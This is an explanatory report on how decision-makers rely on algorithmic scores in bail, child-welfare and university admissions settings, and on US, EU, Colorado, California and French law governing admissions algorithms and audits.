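Before Kentucky's reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained before trial than defendants in cities and suburbs. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes a study by Stevenson, which found that this gap shrank and later reversed. Rural areas responded more to the reform, and release rates elsewhere fell from about 70% in January 2010 to 55% in January 2016. Uneven reliance on advice can therefore reduce a difference if the decision-makers whose decisions are furthest from the advice respond most, but a new difference may open up in the other direction.

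Kentucky's experience also suggests that a recommendation influences people more than a score does. Judges could already see defendants' risk levels before the 2011 reform, which added a recommended decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this happened because judges take less of the blame for a released defendant's later crime if the release followed official advice. A score from 1 to 10 doesn't give admissions officers this protection, so a label such as "recommend for interview" might affect them more.

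### Group gaps that come from uneven use

People can also widen the gap between two groups by following the same advice more readily for one than for the other. Suppose a reader would give two applicants, one from each group, a 5, and the AI gives both an 8. If the reader weights the advice at 0.5 for the first applicant and 0.3 for the second, the final ratings are 6.5 and 5.9.

Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky. In slides on an earlier version of the research, Albright calculates that if judges had always followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores.

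Part of the explanation is which judges responded. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded 3.8 points less to the recommendation, about a quarter of the average effect. This held after Albright accounted for judges' characteristics, local elections and crime rates. A university could find the same pattern if readers of applications from poorer areas were more sceptical of its scores, so it should compare how readers use the scores as well as the scores themselves.

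The evidence from Virginia is less clear. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that once judges had the risk assessment tool, defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. The tool did not increase racial disparities statewide, but Black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants' in the courts that used it most. According to an abstract from another version of the paper, judges followed recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was white.

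Virginia's judges also departed from the scores for reasons many people would defend. They tended to be lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) notes that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the judges had objectives besides those the tool served. If all judges share such an objective, they can override the tool without disagreeing with one another.

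*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) reports a trial that randomised whether a judge saw a pretrial risk score. Seeing the score had little overall effect, but there was tentative evidence that it made the judge more lenient with women, whatever their risk, and stricter with men the score classed as risky. An average effect near zero could therefore hide opposite effects on two groups. Because the trial involved only one judge, it can't show whether scores bring judges' decisions closer together.

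Overriding scores can also narrow a gap between groups. Lee and colleagues describe research by Cheng and colleagues on staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the share of reports selected for investigation. The workers, who could see its scores but used their own judgement, reduced the gap to 9%. This compares the workers with the algorithm, so it doesn't show what they would have done without scores or whether they agreed with each other more.

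The findings from Kentucky and Allegheny County conflict, so a university can't assume that staff will correct a model's bias if they make the final decision. It has to compare three sets of results for each group: the model's recommendations, decisions made with the model and decisions made without it.

### Over-reliance and distrust

Uneven reliance often comes from two opposite mistakes. Some people show automation bias, deferring to a score even when they have information that shows it is wrong. Others show algorithm aversion and stop trusting an algorithm after they see it make an error, even if it is still more accurate than the available human judgement.

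Ideally, people would rely on a score when it is right and override it when it is wrong, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child welfare workers were less likely to follow a displayed score when it was a mistaken estimate of risk, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

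People in the same job differ in how well they override an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who used an algorithm to make bail decisions. When they overrode it at their own discretion, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They appeared to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

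Telling every judge to follow the algorithm would make them agree more and improve most judges' decisions, but it would lose what the best judges add. A university could look for admissions readers as skilled as those judges by checking whose departures from the score turned out well. But it would only learn how admitted students did, so it couldn't properly check decisions to reject applicants whom the score favoured.

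It is also easy to misjudge who gains from advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) examines this with data on 227 radiologists, who assessed 324 cases under three designs. In the first, each radiologist saw different cases with and without AI, so one who happened to get difficult cases without AI would seem to benefit more from it than one who got easy cases. In the second, radiologists assessed the same cases both ways in separate sessions. In the third, they saw the AI's answers only on their second review of a case, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra look. Who gains matters because advice that helps weaker radiologists most will tend to make radiologists more alike in accuracy, while advice that mainly helps those who already know when to doubt it will increase the differences.

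### Changes with repeated exposure

Reliance also changes with experience, and chance can lead two similar readers to use the same score differently. Suppose both initially give it the same weight. One sees it make an obvious mistake in the first week and largely ignores it from then on, while the other sees no such mistake and continues to trust it. By the end of the season, they use the score very differently because of the order in which their files arrived. There is research to support the first reader's reaction. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it too little in later decisions.

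One person's reliance on AI advice can also change over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. A defendant's chance of release therefore depended partly on the date. Admissions officers don't face elections, but a complaint or a critical news story might have a similar effect, and the score would then make each officer's decisions less consistent from one occasion to the next.

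The Intercept (2020) reports that after Kentucky's reform, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that the effect had worn off by 2016. Judges in Virginia also used their tool less over time. A study of only a few weeks would have missed both changes.

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects of exposure to advice into three parts. The immediate effect is what happens when someone sees advice for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change from having seen it on earlier cases. The skilling effect is the difference between someone who had advice and then lost it and someone who never had it. Their definitions concern the results of decisions, but a university could apply them to disagreement between its officers.

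Suppose pairs of officers disagree on 20% of files before they have ever seen a score, 14% when they first see one and 17% after using it for a season. The immediate effect is a fall of 6 percentage points, the habituation effect is a rise of 3, and the total effect is a fall of 3. If the score were then removed and officers disagreed on 22% of files, the skilling effect would be a rise of 2 points from the original 20%, perhaps because they had stopped practising some part of the work.

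Using an AI tool can also improve people's own skills. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated a tool that alerts clinicians to possible mistakes during a patient's visit. Over time, clinicians who used it made fewer common mistakes even before an alert appeared.

These effects complicate trials that show a score on some files and hide it on others. Officers may carry habits from the scored files over to the unscored ones, so their decisions on the unscored files may not reflect unaided judgement. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with this kind of change. They recommend randomising people rather than files, so that some always have the advice, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. This needs more officers than a small admissions office has, but several universities could run such a trial together.

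### Choosing how to give the advice

A university can ask readers to record their own rating before they see the AI's. This preserves an independent judgement, which the university can average with the AI's rating if it wants to avoid the shared errors in the committee example. It also allows the university to calculate how much weight each reader gives the advice:

w = (final rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating)

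A reader who starts at 5, sees the AI's rating of 8 and finishes at 6 has moved a third of the way towards the AI, giving its advice a weight of 1/3. If the average weight differs widely between readers, the advice may be widening their disagreements. If it differs between groups of applicants, the advice may be creating a gap between those groups. The weight can't be calculated when the reader's first rating already matches the AI's, and it is erratic when the two are close.

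The sleep study provides some evidence for showing advice late. The best results came when scorers used the AI for quality control and could see the basis for its suggestions. The coefficient of variation, which measures spread relative to the average, fell from 0.47 for people working alone to 0.35 with AI, and the average error in the number of arousals fell from 34.5 to 20.8. The study reports these as downward trends, so other scorers might not improve as much. Recording a first judgement also takes time and may make readers less willing to reconsider.

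Another option is to flag ratings that seem to differ from what most readers would give. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested this in their apartment experiment. They trained a second model to predict which of two apartments most people would consider more expensive, and it was right 98.4% of the time. They then asked some participants to reconsider pairs where their ranking contradicted the model's prediction.

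The participants' estimates moved about $26,000 closer to the average and $33,000 closer to the real prices. These gains were much smaller than those from showing people predicted prices, but the method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, which makes it better suited to admissions. Telling participants that most people would disagree with their ranking made no significant difference, so asking them to compare the pair again was enough. Reviewing randomly chosen pairs didn't help.

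The model at the start of this section suggests why such flags reduce disagreement. Advice that matches the readers' average makes a − μ zero, so uneven reliance can't add variance. A flag that compares readers with an independent AI score doesn't have this advantage, because that score may be far from all of theirs. But flags based on the majority's view also pull readers towards the majority when it is wrong, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that such flags could silence minority views. An admissions office could reduce this risk by letting readers keep their original rating if they write a short reason, which a colleague would read.

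A university can also give readers feedback on their severity without advising them on any particular applicant. Nguyen and Ridgeway, in *Judges on the Benchmark*, propose such a system for 424 Pennsylvania judges. They compare each judge's sentences with those other judges gave in statistically similar cases. The judges most inclined to incarcerate did so 22 percentage points more often than their colleagues. Nguyen and Ridgeway estimate that if the top fifth of judges halved their difference from colleagues, the statewide incarceration rate would fall by 2 percentage points. They have not tested whether judges would change in response to the feedback.

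Experience with sentencing guidelines suggests that information might have a limited effect on judges if they can ignore it. Anderson, Kling and Stith's *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999) found that the expected difference between two typical judges' prison sentences fell from 4.9 months to 3.9 after the US introduced federal guidelines, which restricted judges' discretion. States with voluntary guidelines saw little or no reduction.

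Admissions offices can more easily correct for severity themselves. If a university assigns files at random and one reader's ratings average 5.2 while everyone else's average 6.0, it can add 0.8 to that reader's ratings, as long as each reader has rated enough files for it to be confident that the difference isn't due to chance. Neither the correction nor the feedback affects pattern noise.

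## What do the law and regulators require of admissions algorithms?

Few laws govern how universities use a model's score. American law mainly limits how they may consider race, whether a person or a model evaluates the applicant. Colorado will soon also require notices and human review. The European Union regulates the models themselves, but most of its rules for admissions tools don't apply until December 2027.

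### What a model may do with race in the United States

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public universities. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Nearly all private universities receive such money, and the Court held Harvard to the equal protection standard. The Court objected that the universities' goals were too vague for judges to measure, that race counted against some applicants, and that the admissions programmes had no end point.

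Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if the applicant connects it to a quality such as courage. But the Court warned universities not to use essays to rebuild the system it had rejected. The same reasoning would apply to a model that inferred race from surnames, as the St George's program did, and then used race in the score.

Ordinary proxies, such as an applicant's school or postcode, are harder to classify. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. In December 2025, the Justice Department deleted the provisions on unintended disparate effects from its own Title VI regulations. If a model disadvantages Black applicants because it uses such proxies, those applicants will have difficulty challenging it unless they can show that the university intended the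 disadvantage.

A university that chooses inputs to increase diversity faces the opposite risk. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's policy of reserving places for top pupils from each middle school, and the Supreme Court later declined to review the case. The Justice Department takes a stricter view in its July 2025 guidance, which treats a neutral criterion as unlawful if an institution chose it as a substitute for race. Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, then head of the department's Civil Rights Division, who called it illegal to use "diversity" essay questions to identify applicants of preferred races.

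| What the university does | Likely position under federal law |
|---|---|
| Gives the model each applicant's race, or sets a cutoff for each race | Unlawful |
| Infers race from names or essays and uses it in the score | Unlawful |
| Uses race in training to narrow a gap, but not in scoring | Disputed |
| Chooses race-neutral inputs partly for their effect on diversity | Appeals courts have allowed similar policies, but the Justice Department may object |
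| Compares scores and errors by race after the decisions | Lawful, though some responses to the results may not be |

Legal scholars disagree about the third row. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warn that courts could treat many fairness corrections as racial classifications. They suggest following government contracting cases, which allow an institution to justify a race-conscious remedy with evidence that it took part in discrimination. The 2023 ruling leaves room for remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. But a university would have to document its own wrongdoing, as the inquiry at St George's did, and few would volunteer to.

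Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that removing bias while building a model isn't preferential treatment, because nobody is entitled to the results of a flawed model. The main obstacle to this argument is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded a promotion exam after seeing the results by race. Kim reads that case narrowly because the candidates had already prepared for and taken the exam. A university that corrected its model before anyone applied would be in a stronger position.

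The 2023 ruling, which came after both articles, makes the stricter reading more likely to prevail, but no court appears to have decided a case about a bias-corrected admissions model. Kim's argument is most persuasive when a correction removes an identifiable error. For example, no applicant could reasonably claim a right to the advantage that St George's gave European names. The argument is weaker when a developer adjusts a model until each group has the same selection rate, because that looks much more like reserving places by race.

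Sex discrimination falls under a different law, Title IX, which doesn't cover undergraduate admissions at most private colleges. Those colleges could therefore give their models an applicant's sex without violating Title IX, though state law might forbid it.

### Federal investigations

The Justice Department has concentrated on whether universities still favour Black and Hispanic applicants. *Justice Department Finds UCLA Law School Discriminates Based on Race in Admissions* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), published on 1 October, announced the department's finding that the school had discriminated against white and Asian applicants in choosing its 2023, 2024 and 2025 classes. The department had accused Duke's law school of discrimination in early August, and George Washington University was the latest to be accused when Higher Ed Dive's *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial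 discrimination in admissions* (2026) appeared at the end of August.

These findings also matter for models, since a law school that trained one on the disputed decisions could reproduce any preference they contain.

The department may soon use AI in these investigations itself. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026), Dhillon told an audience at Harvard on 16 November that the division had traditionally relied on statisticians to analyse admissions data but was now exploring AI. Dhillon, who had recently announced a resignation as the division's chief, did not name any tools. Dhillon also described opening more than 100 investigations and receiving data from dozens of universities every quarter.

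AI could help investigators read the essays and letters that comparisons of grades and test scores leave out, but investigators first need to obtain the files. On 2 November, a federal judge dismissed the department's suit for Harvard's admissions records because the government had not met procedural requirements.

Congress is asking about the tools more directly. On 7 September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, three questions:

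- How do colleges use AI in admissions and in awarding their own scholarships, and how common is this?
- How do they check that its outputs are accurate and treat applicants impartially?
- How do they identify and respond to applicants' own use of AI, and how well does this work?

The answer to the second question could fill a large gap in the public evidence, because universities have released so few results from their own tests. But the auditors could answer it by describing colleges' procedures, because the letter contains no request for them to test any tool.

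Other lawmakers are concerned about competition. MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025) describes a letter in which the heads of the House and Senate Judiciary committees asked whether colleges were using such software to coordinate prices, financial aid and admissions. Colleges that shared a model to coordinate their decisions could face antitrust claims even if the model treated every group equally.

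### Colorado and California

New rules on automated decisions, including admission to educational programmes, take effect in both states on 1 January 2027. Only Colorado's are likely to affect many universities.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. It exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. It also exempts spreadsheets that people have to analyse and that don't use machine learning, so a simple points formula could be exempt.

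A university must post a notice before it uses a covered tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can correct factual errors in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. They must also look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the tool.

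It may be hard to establish whether an advisory score "affects the outcome". The university in Lee and colleagues' trial could point out that the trial found no clear effect, and an applicant could reply that it didn't rule one out. The state's October draft of the detailed rules contains a presumption about when a tool has material influence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks the state to narrow that presumption.

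An earlier draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), shows how detailed the explanations might have to be. A university would have to do more than cite its internal standards. If a score was a main reason for a rejection, the university would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. It would break the rule if it couldn't explain accurately how the tool had influenced the decision, which would be a problem for a university that relied on a language model's own account of its reasons.

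Colleges can meet several of these duties through the procedures they already have under FERPA, the federal law on student records. But FERPA gives rights to people who have attended an institution, not to applicants it rejected. The Colorado act does not make clear how a rejected applicant would use procedures designed for students.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, usually after giving the university 60 days to fix a violation. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the act allows courts to divide the blame between a university and its supplier. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start,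 but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the start date as January.

California's rules explicitly cover "admission or acceptance into academic or vocational programs", according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*. They apply only when a tool substantially replaces human judgement. A tool falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

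The rules also generally apply only to medium and large for-profit organisations, as *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* (Argento, Gordon and Ray) explains for employers. Most well-known universities are public or non-profit, so the rules generally would not cover them. Even a for-profit college may not have to let applicants opt out or appeal if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to perform and the tool does not unlawfully discriminate.

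### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI systems that determine access or admission to education as high-risk. Its preamble explains that these systems can shape a person's education and career, affect their ability to earn a living and perpetuate past discrimination.

The act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work or improve on work a person has already completed, but it never exempts systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. Most tools that score applicants would therefore probably count as high-risk, and a university may not be able to use the exemption even for a model that only checks a reader's essay scores. A fixed formula with rules that people wrote is generally not AI under the act.

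The provider has most of the duties. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. This includes a university that builds a model for its own admissions office. Providers must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it to record its operations and allow human oversight. They must also assess whether the system complies before it goes into use.

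A university that uses a high-risk system must assign trained staff to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. Public universities, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. An applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

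These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education, now begin on 2 December 2027, so universities will complete another full admissions cycle before the duties apply.

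A ban in force since February 2025 prohibits educational institutions from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A university therefore couldn't use software to rate an applicant's enthusiasm from their face or voice in a recorded interview.

The EU also makes it easier to test for bias. Data protection law normally restricts the use of information about ethnicity, but the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias when other data isn't sufficient, subject to strict safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for this use. The act doesn't specify which fairness criterion a university should meet.

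### When is a decision solely automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision and for decisions that national law authorises. When a university relies on consent or a contract, applicants can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.

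A university can't avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions just by having an employee approve every result. Under European regulators' guidance, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned credit, but the reasoning could apply to a supplier of admissions scores if staff nearly always follow them.

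Algorithmic sensitivity would help show whether staff have a real say in admissions decisions. The human decision would look like a formality if applicants' results changed whenever staff saw a different score, but staff involvement would be easier to defend if they often departed from the score after reading the file.

The word "solely" leaves a considerable gap, as England's grading dispute showed in 2020, when the same regulation applied there. Ofqual maintained that its model involved no automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part, although teachers couldn't overrule the model's grades. Britain has since relaxed its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most solely automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

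### Parcoursup and the secrecy of local rankings

Since 2018, most applicants to French higher education have used Parcoursup, a national platform that turns each course's ranking of its applicants into offers. The government published the platform's code, but not the formulas that many courses used to produce a first ranking from grades and other data. Those formulas could determine whether a course gave extra weight to an applicant's school.

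French law normally requires public bodies to disclose the algorithms behind individual decisions. The 2018 law on university admissions made an exception to protect the secrecy of the teaching staff's deliberations. Applicants could ask for the criteria used to judge them and the reasons for their own result, but only after a decision.

UNEF, a students' union, asked the University of the Antilles for the procedures and source code it used to screen applicants. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to hand them over in February 2019, but the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order that June because only applicants had a right to the information. UNEF then challenged the legal exception that limited access to applicants.

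On 3 April 2020, the Constitutional Council upheld the law on the condition that, after each admissions round, every institution publish the criteria it used and, where relevant, explain how far it used algorithms. The Council based this condition on a right of access to public documents, which it derived from the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. It accepted the exception partly because the law did not allow institutions to decide by algorithm alone.

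The ruling gave the public more information than UNEF could previously obtain, but not the code or the exact weights. An applicant can't recalculate their rank from a report that lists "grades" and "motivation". The report also comes too late to help them decide where to apply in that round, though next year's applicants can use it.

### Which kind of selection do applicants consider fairer?

Disclosure affects applicants' trust as well as their legal rights, and applicants don't always prefer human judgement. Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, surveyed 304 students at a German university. The students rated algorithmic selection as fairer than human selection, both in its procedure and in how it distributed places. German universities often select by school grades, so selection by formula may have seemed familiar.

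Research on employment mostly finds the opposite. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) found that people considered hiring by an algorithm less fair than hiring by a person, even one assisted by an algorithm. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) suggests that this is because people think algorithms reduce candidates to numbers and ignore their circumstances. If so, applicants might accept a formula for grades but object to one for essays.

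Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. A university that surveyed only the students it had admitted would therefore overestimate support for its process. Applicants' opinions also cannot be used to tell whether a model is biased, because applicants see only their own results.

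### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor would need far more than a public notice to test a tool independently. The table compares those needs with what the main laws require.

| Evidence | Why the auditor needs it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's existence and role | To know which decisions to examine | Notices in Colorado from January 2027 and the EU from December 2027; published reports in France |
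| Training data, label, inputs and version | To find biased labels and proxies | In the EU, documentation that authorities can inspect; in Colorado, suppliers must describe the categories of data to the university |
| Scores and decisions for all applicants, including those rejected | To measure consistency and differences between groups | Three years of compliance records in Colorado; six months of logs in the EU |
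| Applicants' race, sex and family income | To compare groups | No general duty to link these to scores; the EU permits some use of sensitive data to detect bias |
| A working copy of the model | To change one detail and score the file again | EU authorities can arrange tests; outside researchers have no such right |
| Decisions that staff made without seeing the score | To find out whether the score changed their judgement | None |

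Government investigators have the most access. US federal agencies can demand admissions records from universities they fund, and EU authorities can obtain a provider's training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. None of these laws gives a rejected applicant or an independent researcher the same access. Universities can agree to share admissions data with researchers, with names removed, as some did for the studies of real admissions data.

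Colorado's law also has a gap for models that universities build themselves. It requires developers to provide documentation, but an organisation doesn't count as a developer if it builds a tool for internal use and doesn't make it available to anyone else. A university with its own model would still have to notify applicants and keep records, but it wouldn't have to write the description of training data and known limitations that it could demand from a supplier.

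Short retention periods can also prevent an audit. The EU's six months and Colorado's three years would both have passed before an auditor could compare scores with graduation six years later. The university would have to decide at the start to keep each applicant's file, score and model version for longer, and data protection law would require it to justify doing so.
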